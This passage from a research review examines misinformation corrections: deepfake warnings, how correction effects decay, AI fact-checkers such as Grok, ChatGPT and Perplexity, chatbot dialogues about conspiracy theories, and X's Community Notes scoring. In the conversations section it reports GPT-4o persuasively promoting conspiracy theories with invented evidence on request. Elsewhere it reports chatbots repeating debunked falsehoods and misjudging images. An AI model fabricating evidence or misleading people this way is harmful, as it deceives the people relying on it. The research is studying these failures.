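The main objection is that the setting was fictional. John Carter does not exist, so participants had to judge whether a made-up man was guilty in a story where the video of him was also fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that some may have misunderstood what the video could count as evidence for. They reply that viewers routinely judge characters in films, and that no participant's written explanation showed confusion about the setup. But the film comparison also supports the objection, because some participants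 may have treated the confession as the experimenters' way of telling them what Carter had done.

The results for people who believed the warning need some caution too. The groups were small, with only 30 people in the third experiment. They were also no longer random, since people who accept a warning may differ from those who don't. And the researchers grouped "maybe" with "probably" and "definitely", so someone in this group could still have had real doubts. Comparing everyone who received a warning with the control group avoids these problems and also shows a remaining influence.

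A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found similar results in two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run by an unidentified driver. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician, while a control group saw no video. A deepfake warning reduced judgments of the politician's guilt, but they stayed above those of the control group. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had past fraud convictions. Even together, the warning and this attack on her credibility removed only about half of the video's influence.

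Spearing and colleagues suggest that the accusation filled a gap because the reports included no other suspect. That fits the mental-model account, although they did not test what would happen if participants learned of another driver. They also warned participants only that the content was "likely to be false", so giving the accusation a little weight was more reasonable than it would have been if participants had been told outright that the video was fake.

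The remaining influence may not be specific to video. In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) found that homemade deepfakes of political scandals could plant false memories and, in some cases, reduce voting intention by up to 20%, but were not consistently more effective than plain text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable changes in beliefs or memories after the researchers explained the deception. A fake's influence therefore does not always persist after a correction, though a full debriefing from the people who created the fake is a much stronger correction than a line under a post.

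### Damage to reputations

Using real politicians avoids some of the problems with invented characters. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues in *Communication Research*. They surveyed over 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands three times in 2021. Some Americans saw a fake video of Nancy Pelosi sympathizing with the Capitol rioters, and some Dutch participants saw a fake video of Sybrand Buma, a moderate politician, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Others saw genuine speeches.

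Participants found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, yet they thought less of the politicians after watching them. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician. A fact-check shown right after the video made people even less likely to believe it but did not restore their opinion of the politician. A media-literacy warning beforehand had almost no measurable effect on belief in the video or opinions of the politician.

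Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, and the fact-check did not contribute to this. That is reassuring for people who see the clip once, but in the American sample a second viewing deepened the damage, so a feed that keeps showing people the clip could prolong the harm even if they all know it is fake. A recovery that takes several days would also come too late if the clip appeared just before an election.

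### Before, during or after

A fast correction reaches more people before or while they see a false post. That is valuable if early corrections work at least as well as later ones. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) compared correction timings in two experiments with 2,683 people. Participants rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

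Tags shown after a headline reduced the number of headlines people misjudged by 25.3%, and tags shown alongside it reduced the number by 8.6%. Tags shown before the headline increased errors by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues attribute the pattern to memory. Someone who has just judged a headline receives the tag as feedback, which can be surprising and therefore easier to remember. If readers already know that a headline is false, they may barely read it and so never link it to the tag.

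However, the figures of 25.3% and 8.6% cover true and false headlines together, and much of the advantage of later tags came from the true ones. For false headlines alone, tags shown alongside the headline reduced belief by 0.08 points on a four-point scale and tags shown afterwards reduced it by 0.12, with no significant difference between the two. Platforms rarely label posts as true, so a later correction may have little advantage over one attached to the post.

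The result also doesn't support slow fact-checking, because the tags shown "after" a headline appeared on the next screen, a few seconds later. A correction added to a post ten hours later reaches hardly anyone who has already read it, and new readers see it alongside the post. To reproduce the successful condition, a platform would have to notify people who had seen the false post, as Meta's professional fact-checking program notified people who had shared one. A fast check would let the platform send these notices while people still remembered the post well. The experimenters also asked everyone to judge each headline before the later tag appeared, and they point out that people who scroll mindlessly may not form a clear judgment for the tag to correct.

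An advance warning could easily work at first and then fade, which might explain why results on such warnings appear to conflict. Clark and Lewandowsky found a clear effect when they asked people about one video immediately. Brashier and colleagues waited a week, asked about 36 headlines, and found that tags shown beforehand did not reliably reduce belief. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) followed people for two weeks, testing strong warnings before false political headlines as well as other formats. They concluded that warnings help briefly but that partisan bias returns.

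### How quickly corrections fade

How much of a correction's effect lasts depends on what it is compared with. In their study of corrections and new audiences, Ecker and colleagues asked some groups about false claims immediately and others a week later. The table shows average belief in the claims, and higher numbers mean stronger belief.

| What participants saw | Tested immediately | Tested a week later |
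|---|---|---|
| False claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| False claim and fact-check | 1.92 | 3.82 |

About 63% of the fact-check's benefit remained after a week. The gap in belief between people who had seen only the claim and people who had seen the fact-check shrank from 1.96 to 1.24. Belief doubled among those who had seen the fact-check, returning most of the way to the level of 4.29 among people who had seen neither the claim nor the check. But it also rose among those who had seen only the claim, perhaps because the claim had come to feel familiar.

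Porter, Velez and Wood found that 39% of the initial gain was left after two weeks, but the estimate was imprecise (p = 0.06). Results were more favorable in the four-country experiments, where most effects were still detectable after a similar period. The studies used different claims and scales, so their results can't be combined into a single rate of decay, but they suggest that corrections often lose a substantial part of their effect within weeks.

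Better wording can make a correction's effect fade more slowly. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* compared corrections that gave only the false detail, only the true detail, or both with clear labels. All three formats did better than no correction. Belief in the false headlines rose again over time with each of them, but it stayed lowest when people had seen both details. This is consistent with the advice to supply an alternative, and it suggests that a note saying what really happened works better than a bare "false" tag.

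Outside the laboratory, people may also keep hearing the false claim. Nyhan's example is the rumor that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. After Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who said he was born in the country rose, but by 2012 that share had fallen back to its earlier level. Continued repetition by politicians and the media can undo the effect of even a very clear correction, no matter how quickly the correction was made.

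### Effects on posts without a correction

Warning labels can also change how readers judge posts that don't carry them. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unlabeled ones seem more accurate. Their explanation, quoted in the review *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, is that a missing warning is ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody has checked the headline or that someone has found it true. When they also marked some true headlines as verified, which removed the ambiguity, the effect disappeared.

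Whether readers should trust unlabeled posts more depends on how many false posts checkers label. Suppose half of all posts are true and checkers label a share c of the false ones. The share of unlabeled posts that are true is then 1/(2 − c). If checkers label 90% of false posts, about 91% of the unlabeled ones are true, and readers are right to trust them more. If checkers label only 5%, the figure is 51%, and readers learn almost nothing from a missing label. Readers who expect high coverage when it is low may trust unlabeled posts too much. Publicity about instant automated checking could encourage that mistake if most false posts still went without a visible correction.

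Other experiments have found a spillover in the opposite direction. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports tests on about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, who used a realistic imitation of a social media site. Fact-checks and media-literacy tips reduced belief in false claims but also made people more doubtful of true ones. General warnings may carry a similar risk. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning reduced judgments of guilt without making people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. It also made them less willing to judge Carter guilty when they watched the genuine footage.

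A mistaken warning does more direct harm. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, people who were told that the genuine video was a deepfake were more likely to think it was fake than people who had seen only the general warning. Of those given the false warning, 66% judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 90% of those who saw the same footage without a warning. In the third experiment, a false warning did not significantly affect whether people thought the genuine video was fake. Still, if publishing faster leads to more errors, it could help someone dismiss authentic evidence.

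### Stated and observed sharing

Most of these experiments measured sharing by asking people what they would share. By that measure, labels often affect belief more than sharing. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put labels on posts with AI-generated images. Belief in the posts' claims fell by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other, while willingness to share fell by 0.15 and 0.11. The labels had no significant effect on whether people said they would comment or reply. An engagement-based feed counts replies as well as shares, so a label that convinces readers may not reduce the part of a post's ranking score that comes from replies.

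Survey answers could overstate the effect on real sharing, because participants have just read the label and may want to appear careful. Yet the 24.7% reduction that Martel and Rand found is close to the 25–34% drop in likes and reposts in X's own test of notes. Gentler messages can have only small effects on real users. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes trials of advertisements that reminded people to consider accuracy before sharing. Among people who had previously shared misinformation, the advertisements reduced further sharing of it by 2.6% on Facebook and by up to 6.3% on Twitter. These figures don't estimate the effect of a fact-check, because the advertisements did not correct any particular post.

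In a field experiment on Twitter, reported in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues found 2,000 users who had shared false political news and publicly replied to their tweets with links to fact-checking websites. Afterwards, the users retweeted content from lower-quality sources, with a stronger partisan slant and more toxic language. The changes were small, around 1% for source quality and 3% for toxicity over the next day. The tweets that users wrote themselves did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that a public correction draws people's attention to the social conflict and away from accuracy.

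This differs from the older backfire effect because the experiment did not show that users believed the corrected story more strongly. It also did not measure whether the replies helped other people who read the thread. But the finding matters for how platforms deliver fast corrections. A reply from another account confronts the person who posted the claim in front of an audience, much as a chatbot does when someone brings it into an argument. A label or note addresses everyone who sees the post, and Mosleh and colleagues did not test whether it provokes the same reaction.

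## Tests of machine-written fact-checks: accuracy and effect on readers

In most experiments on readers, researchers or professional fact-checkers wrote the corrections, and the corrections were nearly always right. Programs that write a check within minutes make more mistakes, and readers may treat a check differently when they know a program wrote it.

### How an AI checker works

A typical AI checker is a language model that can use a search engine and other tools. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes one that takes in text and images, searches the web and X, and drafts Community Notes. On average, raters found its notes more helpful than human notes on the same posts. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), Mike Caulfield, who has eight years' experience building automated fact-checkers, shows the steps in more detail. He ran his latest program overnight on 82 photos from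 X and published some of its checks unedited.

The program first has to work out what a post claims, which for a photo depends heavily on the caption. One post showed two children in a shop holding a video game, with a caption presenting them as Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying *San Andreas* in 2004. This could be true only if the two singers knew each other by then and everything in the picture already existed. The program found a March 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy, then found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would go on sale in June 2005.

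If someone has altered a real photo, the program can look for the original and compare the two. Another post showed the wrestler John Cena in a red floral dress. The program found the original, a photo from a Melbourne film set that an Australian newspaper had published in February 2023. In it, Cena wears a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt, but he holds the same paper and looks in the same direction, and a truck's taillight, a white car and the pattern on a wall also match. Some AI image generators add a hidden watermark, such as Google's SynthID. Caulfield's program couldn't read SynthID, so he ran that check himself on a couple of photos.

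The program must also weigh sources that support only part of a claim. One post argued that a back brace had caused President Kennedy's death, using a picture of him having the brace fastened as evidence. The watermark showed that AI had made or edited the picture. But an auction catalogue contained another photo of Kennedy wearing a brace, and a published review of his medical records described the brace's role in his death as disputed. The finished check reported all three points, whereas a verdict of only "false" would have misled readers about the brace.

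Finally, the program writes a verdict, or declines to give one if the evidence is too thin. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) sampled questions that X users put to Grok in January and February 2026. Of the 24,439 posts with a recovered answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined on 2.1%. Its median reply time was 59 seconds. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, so users often had no easy way to check them. Caulfield's program cited a source for nearly every point but took longer, averaging about six minutes per photo if its overnight run lasted eight hours.

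### An early test on readers

A fact-checker can be good at spotting falsehoods without helping readers. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each of 40 real headlines about American politics, half of them true, was likely to be true. They then showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans, with or without a fact-check. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and others decided whether they would share it.

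ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and none of them true. It did much worse on the true headlines, confirming only three. The table shows how its answers changed the share of participants who believed each group of headlines, compared with participants who saw no check.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in belief (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
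| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 |

The main outcome was discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe. ChatGPT's checks lowered discernment by 4.5 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. Six headlines account for about 3.5 of those points. Belief in four of the 20 true headlines fell by 12.8 points, which lowered average belief in true headlines by 2.6 points. Belief in two of the 20 false headlines rose by 9.1 points, which raised average belief in false headlines by 0.9 points.

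ChatGPT often began its "unsure" answers with "It is possible that", and readers who had doubted a false headline may have taken the phrase as mild support for it.

The 18 correct verdicts did little to make up for these losses. DeVerna and colleagues also tested fact-checks by people, which raised discernment by 18.1 points. Of that gain, 15.6 points came from stronger belief in true headlines, while belief in false ones hardly changed. The human checks therefore helped mainly by confirming true headlines, which ChatGPT did for only three out of 20. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers collected the responses to the human checks about a year after the rest.)

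The good and bad effects on sharing roughly canceled out. Participants were 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed, but also 9.8 points more willing to share false headlines that it had labeled uncertain.

The researchers ran the main experiment in March 2023 with a model that relied on what it had learned in training, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current systems. The findings on how readers react to wrong and vague verdicts are still relevant, because newer systems also produce some of both.

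### Grok and Perplexity on X

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied English-language fact-checking requests on X to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI tool that answers questions there. An early draft counted almost 1.4 million requests in about six months of 2025, according to Indicator. Later versions, whose data start in February instead of March, counted 1.67 million and then 1.56 million. Fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

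The researchers compared the bots' ratings of a sample of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The bots did significantly worse, but they weren't necessarily wrong about nearly half of the posts, because the human fact-checkers can also be wrong. If each fact-checker were right 80% of the time, and no two checkers, human or machine, ever made the same mistake, two fact-checkers would agree on 64% of posts (0.8 × 0.8). Under the same assumptions, even a perfect bot would agree with a fact-checker only 80% of the time, and a bot that agreed 54.5% of the time would be right about 68% of the posts.

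Versions of Grok that developers reach through its API, which lets other software use it directly, agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. Their rate of agreement did not differ significantly from the rate between fact-checkers. At least part of the public bot's shortfall therefore came from how X had set it up. Wack and Warren report new figures from the study's September 2026 version, which used 188 posts and three professional fact-checkers. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

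The two bots gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both rated. One called the post true and the other called it false in 13.6% of cases.

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. These newer bots did much better than ChatGPT 3.5, perhaps because they could search for evidence and gave fewer vague answers, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

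Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. General distrust of AI probably does not explain the split. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which fact-checks still helped readers tell true from false when they knew AI was involved. An experiment with fictional posts, described on the LSE USAPP blog (2025), even suggested that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misinformation.

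A more likely explanation is that people treat Grok's name as a political signal because Elon Musk's company makes the bot. This fits the pattern of use, in which people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true for Perplexity. Everyone on X can see which bot is answering, so the partisan split probably affects real replies too.

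### Accuracy in 2026

Tests of newer systems used different models, questions and scoring, so they don't give a single error rate. In January, NewsGuard tested 11 leading chatbots on 10 falsehoods in the news, and they repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). By August, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR had tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

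Full Fact concentrated on false claims that were just starting to circulate, when a fast check would be most useful. From February, its reporters put a neutrally worded question about each claim to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models shortly before publishing their own article, and asked again afterwards. In the first five months they found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Of the 33, 27 concerned a picture or video. Most often a model accepted a fake or gave the wrong location for real footage, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also called genuine footage of a market fire AI-generated. Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated.

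OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used APIs instead of the products most people use. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to posts, not the underlying images or videos. This is a reasonable objection, since a model that can't open a link can only guess what the picture shows, but the model should then have declined to answer. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a later test. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could draw on Full Fact's published articles. X did not respond. Testing through the API may have overstated Grok's accuracy, because the API versions did better than the public bot in Renault and colleagues' study.

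Full Fact's articles often helped the models answer correctly. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window gave the right answer once Full Fact had published its check. A chatbot can reply within a minute, but in cases like this its reply became correct only after human fact-checkers had published their findings. The models also need access to those findings. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organizations blocked the programs that collect web pages for AI systems, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

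In a larger benchmark, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years. Each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Web search improved the results moderately, while evidence selected by the researchers improved them greatly. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* adds that models could do worse on breaking news. In the first minutes after a fabrication appears, usually nobody has selected evidence to give the model.

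The answer can also depend on which model a user asks. The fact-checking company Lenz Research gave 1,000 user-submitted claims to five AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The systems disagreed on 672 of them, according to Particle News' *Study finds top AI models disagree on two-thirds of real-world fact checks*. About half of the disagreements were only one step on a four-step scale, such as "True" against "Mostly True". On the other claims in dispute, about 343, at least two systems were two or more steps apart.

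Chatbots can also repeat false stories after fact-checkers have debunked them. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticized Armenia's prime minister. Eleven of the 24 answers were a confident yes, months after the journalists' fact-checking unit had exposed fake videos of rock stars doing so.

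Caulfield's results from November were much better. He judged the 82 checks beyond what almost anyone could do, although many relied on earlier fact-checks of the same or similar photos. He published no count of errors and says people still need to validate the results, but he expects that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. The best programs can already do expert work on circulating photos when they have suitable tools and a few minutes per photo. The quick chatbot answers that most people see seem less reliable, especially for new pictures and videos.

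### False alarms in a mostly true feed

Most of these tests use claims that someone already suspects are false. A program that checked every post in a feed would mostly check true ones, since trusted content is far more common than misinformation, as DeVerna and colleagues point out. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 posts if 2% were false and the checker were right 95% of the time on both true and false posts.

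| | False posts | True posts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as false | 190 | 490 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

The checker catches nearly every false post, but 490 of its 680 flags, or 72%, are wrong. True posts are so numerous that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than there are false posts. The checker would need to be more than 98% accurate on true posts for most of its flags to be right, and about 99.8% accurate for nine out of ten to be right.

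A much larger share of the same checker's flags would be correct if it answered only when users asked. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample that received a true or false verdict as true. If that share is accurate, a checker that was right 95% of the time would flag 4,617 false posts and 257 true ones out of every 10,000, so about 95% of its flags would be correct. But it would have to wait for someone to ask, and it would miss any false post that nobody questioned.

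Declining to answer when the evidence is weak also makes a checker's flags more reliable, but it means catching fewer false posts. Suppose this removes 90% of the checker's wrong flags and half of its correct ones. It would then flag 95 false posts and 49 true ones. About two thirds of its flags would be right, but it would catch fewer than half of the false posts. The human raters of Community Notes also filter out mistakes, but more slowly.

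Wrong flags also make people doubt true posts, as happened in the ChatGPT experiment. If a platform automatically demoted every flagged post, true posts flagged by mistake would lose reach too.

### Conversations with a chatbot

Unlike a label, a chatbot can also answer a reader's own arguments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) instructed GPT-4 Turbo to talk 2,190 Americans out of a conspiracy theory that each of them believed. Belief in the theory fell by 20% on average, and Nieman Lab reports that the effect was just as strong at least two months later, unlike that of many ordinary corrections. A fact-check of a sample of the model's arguments found that 99% were true, according to Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*.

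Follow-up studies suggest that the evidence itself changes people's minds. In *Just the facts*, the effect disappeared only when the chatbot had to argue without counterevidence. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, Dolan (2025) describes a study in which it made no difference whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the approach to much older prejudices.

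Long-standing conspiracy theories are easier to rebut because plenty of evidence against them is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a harder test with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can reduce belief in theories that are still emerging. However, even a few days is late for correcting a viral post.

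Similar conversations can also make people believe false things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale in three of their four experiments.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
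|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as persuasive when it argued for the theories as when it argued against them, and the standard version complied with requests to promote them as readily as the version without safeguards. Participants found the model more informative when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. Some of the evidence it gave for the theories was invented. When the standard model argued for a theory, 22.8% of its checkable claims were false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. The instruction to be accurate reduced the 22.8% to 5.9% and cut the increase in belief by almost two thirds.

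Other results were more encouraging. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. People also wrote mock social media posts, which improved greatly after conversations against a theory but changed little after conversations for one. The danger therefore comes mainly from models whose operators allow or instruct them to mislead people.

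A label that people see while scrolling probably would not have the same benefits. The participants had agreed to take part, described a theory in their own words and read several replies to their own arguments. A label gives everyone the same short message, and many people barely glance at it.

People who seek out a check may also differ from those who don't. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, some participants could choose whether to open ChatGPT's answers. About half opened nearly all, and the rest opened only a few. When people opened an answer, they were more likely to share the headline, whether it was true or false, and more likely to believe false headlines, even ones ChatGPT had correctly called false. The researchers suspect that many had already made up their minds and wanted confirmation or wanted to see whether the AI was wrong. On X, about a quarter of the questions to Grok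 in Wack and Warren's sample were rhetorical or weren't really questions.

Most importantly, a conversation helps only the people who have it. If 1% of a false post's audience discuss it with a chatbot and their belief falls by 20%, average belief across the audience falls by only 0.2%. The late label in the earlier example reduced average belief by 5.5%, even though 80% of the audience never saw it. Grok's public replies can also inform other people in the thread, but research that Wack and Warren cite found that these replies often reach only small audiences.

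## Community Notes records: why faster writing has not meant faster publication

Even when a program drafts a Community Note quickly, volunteers still have to rate it before it can be published. X's public records show how long that takes and how often notes are published.

### From request to publication

Human contributors can write a note on any post at any time, while an AI note writer has to wait until readers' requests or questions bring the post into one of the feeds X supplies to AI writers. Other contributors then rate each submitted note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. About once an hour, X's software refits its scoring model to the ratings that 1.5 million people have given to roughly 3 million notes.

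The bridging algorithm uses this equation to predict how rater u will score note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is how generous the rater usually is compared with others. The product f_u × f_n represents viewpoint. The software uses past ratings alone to place each rater (f_u) and each note (f_n) on a single scale, which on X roughly matches political left and right. When the rater and the note are on the same side, the product is positive and the predicted rating is higher. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, which measures how much people like the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoint would predict.

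Suppose μ is 0.3 and two raters of average generosity (i_u = 0) have positions of +1 and −1. For a partisan note with i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.6, the model predicts a rating of 1.0 from the rater at +1 and −0.2, effectively zero, from the rater at −1. For a note with i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0, it predicts 0.8 from both. If many more raters at +1 praise the partisan note, the model attributes most of that praise to shared viewpoint, so the note's helpfulness score barely rises.

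X's main scorer publishes a note only if i_n is at least 0.40 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. The partisan note fails both tests, and the other passes both. The scorer also applies further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. X has added other scorers that can also publish notes, including one in late 2025 that can do so with fewer ratings. A note that passes stays hidden for another 30 to 60 minutes. Its status can still change until X locks it two weeks after the note was written.

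### Why good notes wait for more ratings

The helpfulness score is not a simple average. When the software fits the model, it applies a penalty that pulls every note's score toward zero, and the pull is strongest when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the penalty works as if every note started with 8.97 imaginary ratings of zero. Let k be the number of real ratings and r their average after subtracting the baseline and the effects of generosity and viewpoint. Then:

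i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Requiring i_n to be at least 0.40 and solving for k gives:

k ≥ 0.40 × 8.97 / (r − 0.40)

A note therefore needs 9 ratings if r is 0.8, 18 if r is 0.6 and 36 if r is 0.5. If r is 0.40 or lower, no number of ratings is enough. Even a note that every rater marks "helpful" has to wait for enough ratings. If each rater's usual average is 0.3 and viewpoint plays no part, each rating is worth 0.7 and the note needs 12 of them.

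Under the formula, a "helpful" rating can also push a borderline note below the 0.40 threshold. This can happen when the rater's scores average 0.7, because the "helpful" rating then adds only 0.3.

Laprevotte used his own approximate copy of the main scorer to estimate how many notes were held back only by too few ratings. Of 529,847 undecided notes that met the scorer's other main requirements, about a third (178,783) had a high enough average but too few ratings. Most of these have little chance of ever being published. Among the older ones, 44.3% received no further ratings from established contributors after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third. Miller and colleagues also found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than 10 ratings, which is the minimum for publication in practice.

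Processing adds a further delay. Laprevotte estimates that ratings take 20 minutes to reach the scorer and that X then holds an approved note for an average of 45 minutes. Even if a program drafted a note instantly and volunteers rated it instantly, ordinary users would wait just over an hour to see it. The median tweet in the 2023 study of view counts received half of its first-day views within 80 minutes.

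### Testing a quicker rule

X could publish notes sooner by requiring less evidence. Laprevotte tested this on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, replaying their ratings in the order they arrived. His alternative rule compares a note with notes that X had already decided on, using eight measures: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters and the number of strongly partisan raters, each counted separately for the two sides of the viewpoint scale. To be published, a note must have a minimum amount of support and do at least as well on every measure as five notes that X published earlier. No note that X rejected may match or beat it on all eight measures. The note must also pass these tests after one additional, maximally hostile rating.

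The rule would have published 105,019 notes, compared with X's 91,670. It missed about a quarter of the notes X published but added 35,945 others. On notes that both published, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster, after allowing for the same processing and holding delays. The average lead was 9.3 hours because X took very long to publish some notes, many of which the rule would have published much sooner.

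The time saved depends heavily on how many additional hostile ratings a note must be able to withstand. The last column of the table shows the share of ratings on the added notes that were helpful, counting only contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. For the notes X itself published, that share was 90.8%.

| Hostile ratings a note must withstand | Notes added | Median lead over X | Helpful ratings |
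|---|---|---|---|
| None | 139,019 | 3.3 hours | 82.7% |
| One | 35,945 | 0.9 hours | 85.8% |
| Two | 8,588 | 0.5 hours later than X | 85.0% |

Dropping the safeguard more than triples the median time saved, but it admits notes that people find less helpful. Requiring notes to withstand two hostile ratings makes the rule slower than X. Even with the middle setting, about a third of the notes added before X locked their status would no longer have qualified when it did. A replay also can't show how earlier publication would have changed a note's later ratings.

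### What X's own program speeds up

Before volunteers can rate an AI-written note, the program has to find the post. X supplies posts to AI note writers through four feeds, which Miller and colleagues describe. A post can enter the largest feed after a single informal signal, such as someone asking Grok about it, and it moves into smaller feeds as formal requests accumulate. The table shows how old posts were when they appeared in each feed in June 2026, and what share of posts with a published human-written note each feed included.

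| Feed | Posts per day | Median age of posts | Posts with a published human note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

Even in the fastest feed, half of the posts are more than three hours old when a program receives them. Viral fabrications may attract questions sooner than the typical post, and a tenth of the posts in the XXL feed arrive within nine minutes. But X gives new AI writers only the small feed. Access to the XXL feed requires a record of success, including at least 100 more published notes than rejected ones in the past 90 days.

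X also limits how many notes a program can submit each day, based on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that X published minus the share that raters rejected. A program with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit the maximum of 500. Among human-written notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% were published and 9.0% were rejected. A program with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could submit only about five notes a day.

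X's own program, the Community Writer, is highly selective. Over four weeks, 682,889 posts appeared in the XXL feed, and the program's prediction model passed 17.1% on for drafting. Posts the model passed over could come back through a smaller feed. The program drafted notes for 76,787 posts, submitted notes on 8,981 and got them published on 946. One of its filters compares screenshots of the post and the cited source. If a note says that an old photo is being presented as new, the source must show exactly the same photo. The program retries some very recent posts after 45 minutes, when readers may have supplied more information. It can delete a note after as few as three ratings.

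This selectivity uses volunteers' time well. In June, the program wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, but its notes received only 22% of ratings. On posts where both the program and another writer had an undeleted note, the program's note came first 60% of the time. Across all writers, X published 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer started a year earlier.

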